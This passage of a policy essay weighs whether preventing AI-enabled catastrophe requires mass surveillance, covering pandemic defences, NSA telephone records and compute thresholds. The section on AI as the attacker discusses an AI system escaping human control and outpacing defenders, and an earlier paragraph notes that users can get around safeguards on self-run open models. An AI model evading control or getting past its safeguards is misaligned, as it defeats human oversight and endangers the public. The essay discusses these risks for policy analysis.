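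### Biology

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and injected. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Britain took 326 days from then to authorize the first vaccine that had passed large trials, which was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine. The G7 countries have since adopted a goal of 100 days.

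The table shows how far an outbreak would spread in that time if 1,000 people were infected when someone noticed it. The figures assume that growth never slows, which is unrealistic once many people are immune or staying at home.

| Time for infections to double | Infections after 30 days | Infections after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 million | Everyone |
| 7 days | 20,000 | 20 million |
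| 14 days | 4,400 | 141,000 |

Covid-19 infections doubled about every three days in many places before people changed their behaviour. At that rate, even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late, and one that took 326 days would come too late at any of the three rates. Vaccinating people after a vaccine is authorized also takes time. A year after the first Covid-19 vaccinations, about half of the world's population had received a full course.

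So a vaccine can save most people only if something else slows the outbreak first. Detecting the outbreak earlier helps, for instance by testing sewage for unfamiliar genetic sequences. If infections double every three days, noticing the outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 100,000 gains about 20 days. But detection is least reliable against a pathogen that spreads for years before it makes people ill, such as HIV, which spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981.

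Protective equipment and clean air can work on the first day, before anyone has identified the pathogen. They also don't have to be nearly as reliable as the police, because a leaky mask may lead to one more infection, while a plotter who slips past the police might kill a billion people. If each infected person would infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once these defences block more than two thirds of transmissions. For a disease as contagious as measles, where each person would infect about 15 others, they need to block more than 93 percent.

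Those percentages look achievable with existing equipment. An N95 respirator that fits well filters out at least 95 percent of the small particles used to test it. If a room's air changes once an hour and nothing else removes airborne virus, filters that add the equivalent of five more changes cut its build-up by about 83 percent. In 2022 researchers reported that far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light seems to do little harm to skin and eyes, removed 98 percent of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber. Clean air protects people less when they are talking face to face. Masks protect only people who have them and keep them on, and in early 2020 even hospitals ran short of them.

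Barnett and Scher's pessimism about biology is therefore fair at present, because hardly any country could immediately give every essential worker a good respirator. Their pessimism about what is possible is less convincing, at least for a single pathogen that spreads through the air and makes people ill quickly. But an attacker could release several pathogens, or one that destroys crops, and much of this equipment would then be useless.

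AI shortens the time to prepare defences. The best open models trail the closed ones by four to eight months in general ability, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with, and users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer, the period before open models catch up with closed ones, had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If the lag in biology is similar to the lag in general ability, that buffer has probably run out.

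Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments can still intervene at the practical steps between having the information and carrying out an attack. Some of what they call resilience, such as screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials, works by controlling scarce inputs. These measures make an attack harder but don't protect people exposed to a pathogen after its release. If home laboratories weakened those barriers, defence would depend on masks, filters and vaccines, which take years to build up and install.

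### When the AI is the attacker

In all these cases a person misuses a tool, and the defenders may have had a better version of it for months. Toner says her argument doesn't cover losing control of an AI system. She writes that people have long experience of adapting when dangerous tools spread, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

A superintelligent system that escaped control would have a head start over defenders. They could use only weaker systems against it, or similar systems that they might have no more reason to trust. Barnett and Scher argue that strategies built on defence assume AI alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, will be relatively easy. They think it could be very hard, and if failure caused human extinction, nobody would be left to adapt.

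A system could also escape control without being superintelligent. Secure networks and good protection against pathogens would hinder it, as they would a human attacker, and Barnett and Scher accept that defences might in principle limit the harm. They disagree with advocates of defence partly about how far ahead of the defenders such a system would be. Tests like Zero Energy can't settle that question, because they measure models that people can still switch off.

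Buterin himself doesn't rely on defence alone. In January 2025 he wrote that if rules on legal liability proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

Defence is therefore most promising against misuse, which would eventually take the most surveillance to prevent. It is least promising against loss of control, but inspecting data centres may be enough to prevent that as long as building an AI system capable of escaping human control takes a very large number of chips.

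## Whether the need for surveillance is a reason to give up prevention

Suppose some technology meets all five premises, so the necessity claim is true. Critics who conclude that governments should give up on prevention still have to compare the danger of the technology with the danger of surveillance, and both are hard to measure.

Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization this century. Pervasive surveillance would cut that to 2 percent but raise the chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny from 1 percent to 5 percent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance lowers the combined risk from about 11 percent to about 7, and the critics are wrong. They would be right if surveillance raised the chance of tyranny to 12 percent, for a combined risk of about 14 percent, or if it cut the chance of catastrophe only to 8 percent, for a combined risk of about 13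 percent.

The comparison needs the probabilities of catastrophe and of tyranny, each with and without surveillance. People tend to forget that catastrophe can still happen with surveillance and that tyranny can still arise without it. Surveillance also has a guaranteed drawback, because everyone has to live under observation even if nothing ever goes wrong.

### How bad the surveillance could be

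Better tools for social control could protect despots from rebellion, as Bostrom acknowledges, and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives could no longer take refuge in anonymity. Others might become guarded and bland, for fear that an outrage mob would find something they once said. There is also a danger that a pernicious ideology or interest group could capture a world government, which might then never allow anybody to try an alternative.

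People who know that someone is recording them would censor themselves even under a good government, so rules against official abuse would only partly prevent self-censorship.

Bostrom uses the phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" for a system that a well-meaning government builds and leaves mostly unused. He quotes the privacy writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but if a worse government later took power, the cameras would already be in place and it would only have to switch them on.

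Dictators have usually needed a lot of help. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants to watch 16 million people. Some of those employees and informants could have refused orders, leaked information or worked slowly. A system in which AI does most of the watching needs far fewer accomplices, so it removes one of the limits on tyranny.

How much this matters depends partly on how long such a regime could last. The economist Bryan Caplan examined that question in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), written for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. In an extract on Econlib (2005), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Soviet killing fell sharply after Stalin died, and China began to open up after Mao. He asked whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck.

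Caplan thought the main weakness of totalitarian regimes was succession. A regime lasts only if its next leaders stay committed, and contact with freer countries tends to demoralize them. But a regime that shut its future leaders off from the outside world would fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so Caplan considered movement towards one the main political danger, and he thought the main technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem. Stephen Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, suggests that AI could solve it by letting a regime encode its ideology and aims in a system that never dies.

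In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. Clare's article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, based on a calculation it describes as highly simplified. Both numbers are guesses, and neither measures how much a particular surveillance system would add to the risk, which is what critics of prevention need to know. If the chance of any world government were one in five, and all of Caplan's 5 percent came from that possibility, the risk given a world government would be 25 percent.

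Caplan concluded from the history of totalitarianism that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He feared that exaggerated worries about doomsday would become the excuse for a world government. As an example, he noted that countries that did little about poverty often grew rich, while some that declared total war on it starved. This is good evidence about problems that people can survive while they wait, but much weaker evidence about a technology that might kill most people the first time someone misuses it.

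Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, argues that Bostrom's surveillance state would be a bad idea even if existential risk were all that mattered. States have committed the worst massacres in history. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed around a fifth of Cambodia's population. A state responsible for preventing every catastrophe has to stay in power to do its job, so it would come to treat opposition as a threat to human survival. It would also have a reason to suppress harmless inventions, because new industries create new groups that want power. Some of those inventions might have protected people from the dangerous ones.

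Tabarrok also doubts that such a state would stick to its purpose. Governments often have the power to solve a problem and don't use it. Most of them pay farm subsidies that economists have long thought wasteful, because farmers are better organized than taxpayers. The surveillance state would need advanced AI to interpret everybody's video, and perhaps nuclear weapons to deter rebels, so it would be developing the technologies it was supposed to control.

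The point about AI is strong, since a panopticon that stopped people from building dangerous AI would probably connect a very capable AI system to the police. Tabarrok's claim that the state would also search for new weapons is less convincing. Governments build weapons of mass destruction largely because they fear each other, and a world government would have no foreign rivals, though it might fear a civil war. He also accepts that limited international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce risk, and gives nuclear weapons as a case where agreements and monitoring have helped. So his argument is mainly against the panopticon, and applies much less to inspecting data centres.

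### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that don't

If engineers could build surveillance that catches plotters but is useless to dictators, most of these objections would no longer be convincing. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates, and officials see only the information they need for a legitimate purpose. He sees no fundamental barrier to it, but says more study is needed to judge how likely it is to be achieved.

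Parts of structured transparency already work. In 2008 Danish farmers traded sugar beet contracts through an auction that calculated the market price without revealing anyone's bid. In 2015 Estonian researchers used similar cryptography to compare tax and education records that two agencies could not show each other. Early body scanners at American airports showed officers an image of the passenger's naked body, but since 2013 software has looked for hidden objects instead and marked their position on a generic outline.

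Each of these systems answers a narrow question fixed in advance. Nobody has built one that interprets the daily life of a whole population, and nobody has shown that the parties who must consent would stay independent of a government that could arrest them.

In August 2021 Apple announced software that would compare photos on their way to its cloud storage with a list of known child abuse images. The list would contain only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied, and Apple could see nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Within weeks, people had found pairs of different pictures that the matching software could not tell apart. The cryptography was the part that worked best. Critics objected that governments would press for other kinds of images to go on the list, and mostly doubted that Apple and its partners could keep refusing. Apple dropped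 the plan in December 2022.

Barnett and Scher ask about AI monitors that would delete the data they had examined. This is technically easy because running a language model does not change its parameters, so the model retains nothing once the operator deletes the input. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, processes AI requests on servers designed to keep no user data, and outside researchers can inspect the software.

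It is much harder for a government to prove that it didn't copy the video before the monitor analyzed it. Deletion also doesn't control what the monitor reports. The same model could look for people growing pathogens or people organizing a strike, depending on its instructions, and in either case it could delete everything except their names. Wiping its memory would protect people from blackmail and from officials who search old records for something to use against them, but not from whoever writes the instructions, and it would not reduce false alarms.

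Bostrom also argues that a surveillance project started in calm conditions might lower the risk of totalitarianism, because it could forestall a more dangerous one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. This is plausible, since people tend to accept worse terms when they are afraid. But the argument assumes that the government would be content with the earlier, more careful system once the crisis came.

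American history offers a bad precedent, because a surveillance system that lawmakers designed in calm times did not prevent a worse one later. In 1978, after investigations had exposed years of abuses, Congress created a special court to approve intelligence wiretaps. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government bypassed the court. From late 2001 to early 2006, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected telephone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. The 1978 system may have helped later, since the programme eventually came under the court's supervision, but the court then approved the bulk collection.

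### The danger of doing nothing

Belrose and Matthew Barnett warned that enforcing a pause could end in tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers in their proposed treaty, but they think the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. Stopping the project would give societies time to create institutions that could control it.

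The treaty's proposed safeguards are control by several countries, narrow legal powers and transparency. Each has precedents, but nobody has negotiated or tested them for this purpose. Under the draft, the United States and China would share control at first. They would have strong reasons to catch each other breaking the rules on chips, but little reason to stop each other from abusing their own citizens.

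An earlier assessment from the same institute was also more modest. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher rated the risk of "bad lock-in", which includes a stable global dictatorship, as medium under a halt, medium in a lightly regulated world like today's, and high under an American government race to build advanced AI. These ratings are coarse, and the present course could turn into a government race. Still, they support the claim that a halt is safer than a race, and give less support to the claim that a halt is far safer than the status quo.

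The argument about a handful of rulers also fits awkwardly with MIRI's other views. It requires a superintelligence that does what its owners want, whereas MIRI expects a superintelligence to kill everyone, including its owners. The argument should be more persuasive to critics of a pause who are optimistic about alignment, because they expect the technology to be controllable and therefore have to say who will control it.

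A world without a pause may also end in mass surveillance. Suppose that a system capable of devastating civilization costs $1 billion to train and that the cost falls fourfold every year, the rate Amodei guessed. After about nine and a half years, it would cost $2,000, the price of a good home computer. If a treaty froze chip technology and slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, reaching that price would take about 32 years. So if cheap AI of this kind can't be controlled without watching everyone, unrestricted development would bring the need for surveillance forward by more than 20 years. The need could come sooner still if somebody published the weights of a dangerous model.

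It is hard to argue against a pause solely on the ground that prevention would require surveillance. If cheap AI would be catastrophic and only a police state could control it, then without a pause governments will still have to decide whether to create one, possibly after a disaster, when the public would agree to almost anything. If cheap AI would not be catastrophic, a pause is unnecessary and the surveillance argument adds little. A critic can argue that the danger is real but small enough to live with, but that argument depends on an estimate of the danger, not on the horrors of surveillance.

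Critics' better answer is that AI-based defenses may arrive before dangerous AI becomes cheap. Companies that built well-behaved AI first could use it to repair software, design vaccines and defend against other people's systems. By the time somebody could train a dangerous model at home, the defenders might have a much more capable model running on a million times as much hardware. This advantage would matter a great deal in a contest between hackers but less against a new pathogen, since masks and filters have to be in place before an outbreak.

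Critics who rely on that answer have to assume that alignment is easy enough to solve without a pause, and that governments will not build a panopticon while they wait for the defences. They also have to trust whoever owns the best AI not to use it against everyone else.

Supporters of a pause need the world to use the time well. If nobody solves alignment or builds better defences in those 32 years, the pause will only have postponed the choice between catastrophe and surveillance, though many people would think a two-decade delay was worth having. Supporters also have to assume that officials who start by inspecting chips won't end up inspecting homes for some other reason. The drift claim is that they will, and it can be checked against the historical record.

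### American telephone records

After 2001 the NSA built a database of nearly all the call records that certain American telephone companies generated. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) describes how it worked. The records included the two numbers, the date, the time and the length of each call, but not what anyone said. An analyst could search for a number only after one of 22 officials had found reasonable suspicion that it was connected with terrorism.

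The search then extended to everyone who had been in contact with that number, their contacts, and their contacts' contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one approved search would cover about a million numbers. In 2012 the special court let the NSA run such searches automatically and keep all the results in a separate store.

From 2006 the programme's legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency chaired by David Medine, reviewed the programme after Edward Snowden revealed it in June 2013 and found that the law did not authorize it. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and if every call in the country counts as relevant, the requirement limits nothing. Two of the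 five members dissented, considering the government's reading of the law reasonable, according to Just Security, a site about national security law.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had access to classified briefings, but its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board recommended ending the programme, and the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014) described this as the sharpest official criticism so far.

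This is good evidence for the drift claim. An emergency measure became permanent, and a law about particular investigations became the basis for collecting nearly everybody's records, mostly in secret. The board found no significant intentional misuse, which is the kind of abuse people fear most. The violations it did find came from the system's complexity and size. That is only partly reassuring, because violations can happen even when the operators mean well.

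The record also gives supporters of surveillance reason to worry that people could lose their privacy and gain very little protection. But it doesn't show that Bostrom's panopticon would catch no one. Telephone records show much less than a camera worn around the neck would, and a list of calls would reveal little about someone working alone.

Congress narrowed the programme in June 2015. The new law ended bulk collection, left the records with the telephone companies and let the NSA request only those within two steps of a suspect. The NSA still received more than 500 million records in 2017, from about 40 targets. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed this version of the programme too. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, writes that the programme led to one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019, and that only two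 of the 15 intelligence reports that drew on it gave the FBI new information. The NSA stopped using the programme in 2019, and its legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

So monitoring can shrink as well as grow, though in this case it took more than 13 years and a leak. Other surveillance has lasted longer. In 2018 and 2024, Congress renewed the law behind the NSA's collection of foreigners' messages, which also picks up Americans' messages to them.

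Secrecy would probably matter a lot for AI. If an agency published its rules, the public could see whether it followed them. But Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies help find hidden chips, and the public would know much less about that part of the search.

### Ten thousand dollars and 10^24 FLOP

American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, which set that threshold in 1972 under a 1970 law. By 2025 the Treasury had still not raised the threshold, although it then took roughly $77,000 to buy what $10,000 had bought in 1972. A rule that once covered only very large sums had therefore come to cover purchases as ordinary as a used car. Financial institutions filed about 20.8 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that adjusting the threshold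 for inflation would have cut the number by at least 90 percent, or nearly 19 million reports a year.

This did not require any official to want more power, but the Treasury has also sometimes expanded the reporting deliberately. In 2025 it ordered money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in parts of Texas and California to report cash transactions above $200.

A fixed FLOP threshold can also cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model of that size, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by the middle of 2025. Training a model with 10^24 FLOP, the size MIRI would prohibit, cost about $1.4 million at 2023 prices. If the price of computing halved every two to three years, it would cost between $1,400 and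 $14,000 two decades later, and a rule written for companies would also apply to hobbyists. MIRI's treaty would restrict better chips to try to prevent this, but an ordinary national law would not.

The two thresholds differ in how a legislature should update them. Inflation makes a $10,000 payment less remarkable every year, so the government could raise the threshold to $77,000 and lose little of the information it originally wanted. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they make a model trained with the same number of FLOP more capable. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, which is below the 10^22 FLOP at which their treaty starts to require approval. Raising the threshold to spare hobbyists would let through the models that the rule was meant to stop, and even a fixed threshold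 would eventually do so.

Lowering the FLOP threshold for this reason would not be drift, but outsiders might struggle to tell the difference. An agency that simply wanted more power would give the same explanation, and it would hold much of the evidence about which models are dangerous. Independent experts who could check that evidence would be a more useful safeguard here than a threshold fixed in law.

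The US government has already dropped one rule of this kind. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Telephone surveillance was harder to end, but Section 215's expiry date helped. Congress had to decide what to do in 2015, and in 2020 the authority lapsed because legislators could not agree to renew it. The $10,000 threshold has no expiry date, so it covers more transactions every year unless somebody raises it.

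An AI treaty could likewise give its monitoring powers an expiry date. This would help protect against drift, but people who think the first violation could kill everyone would be reluctant to accept it, because a deadlocked legislature could then end the pause by accident.
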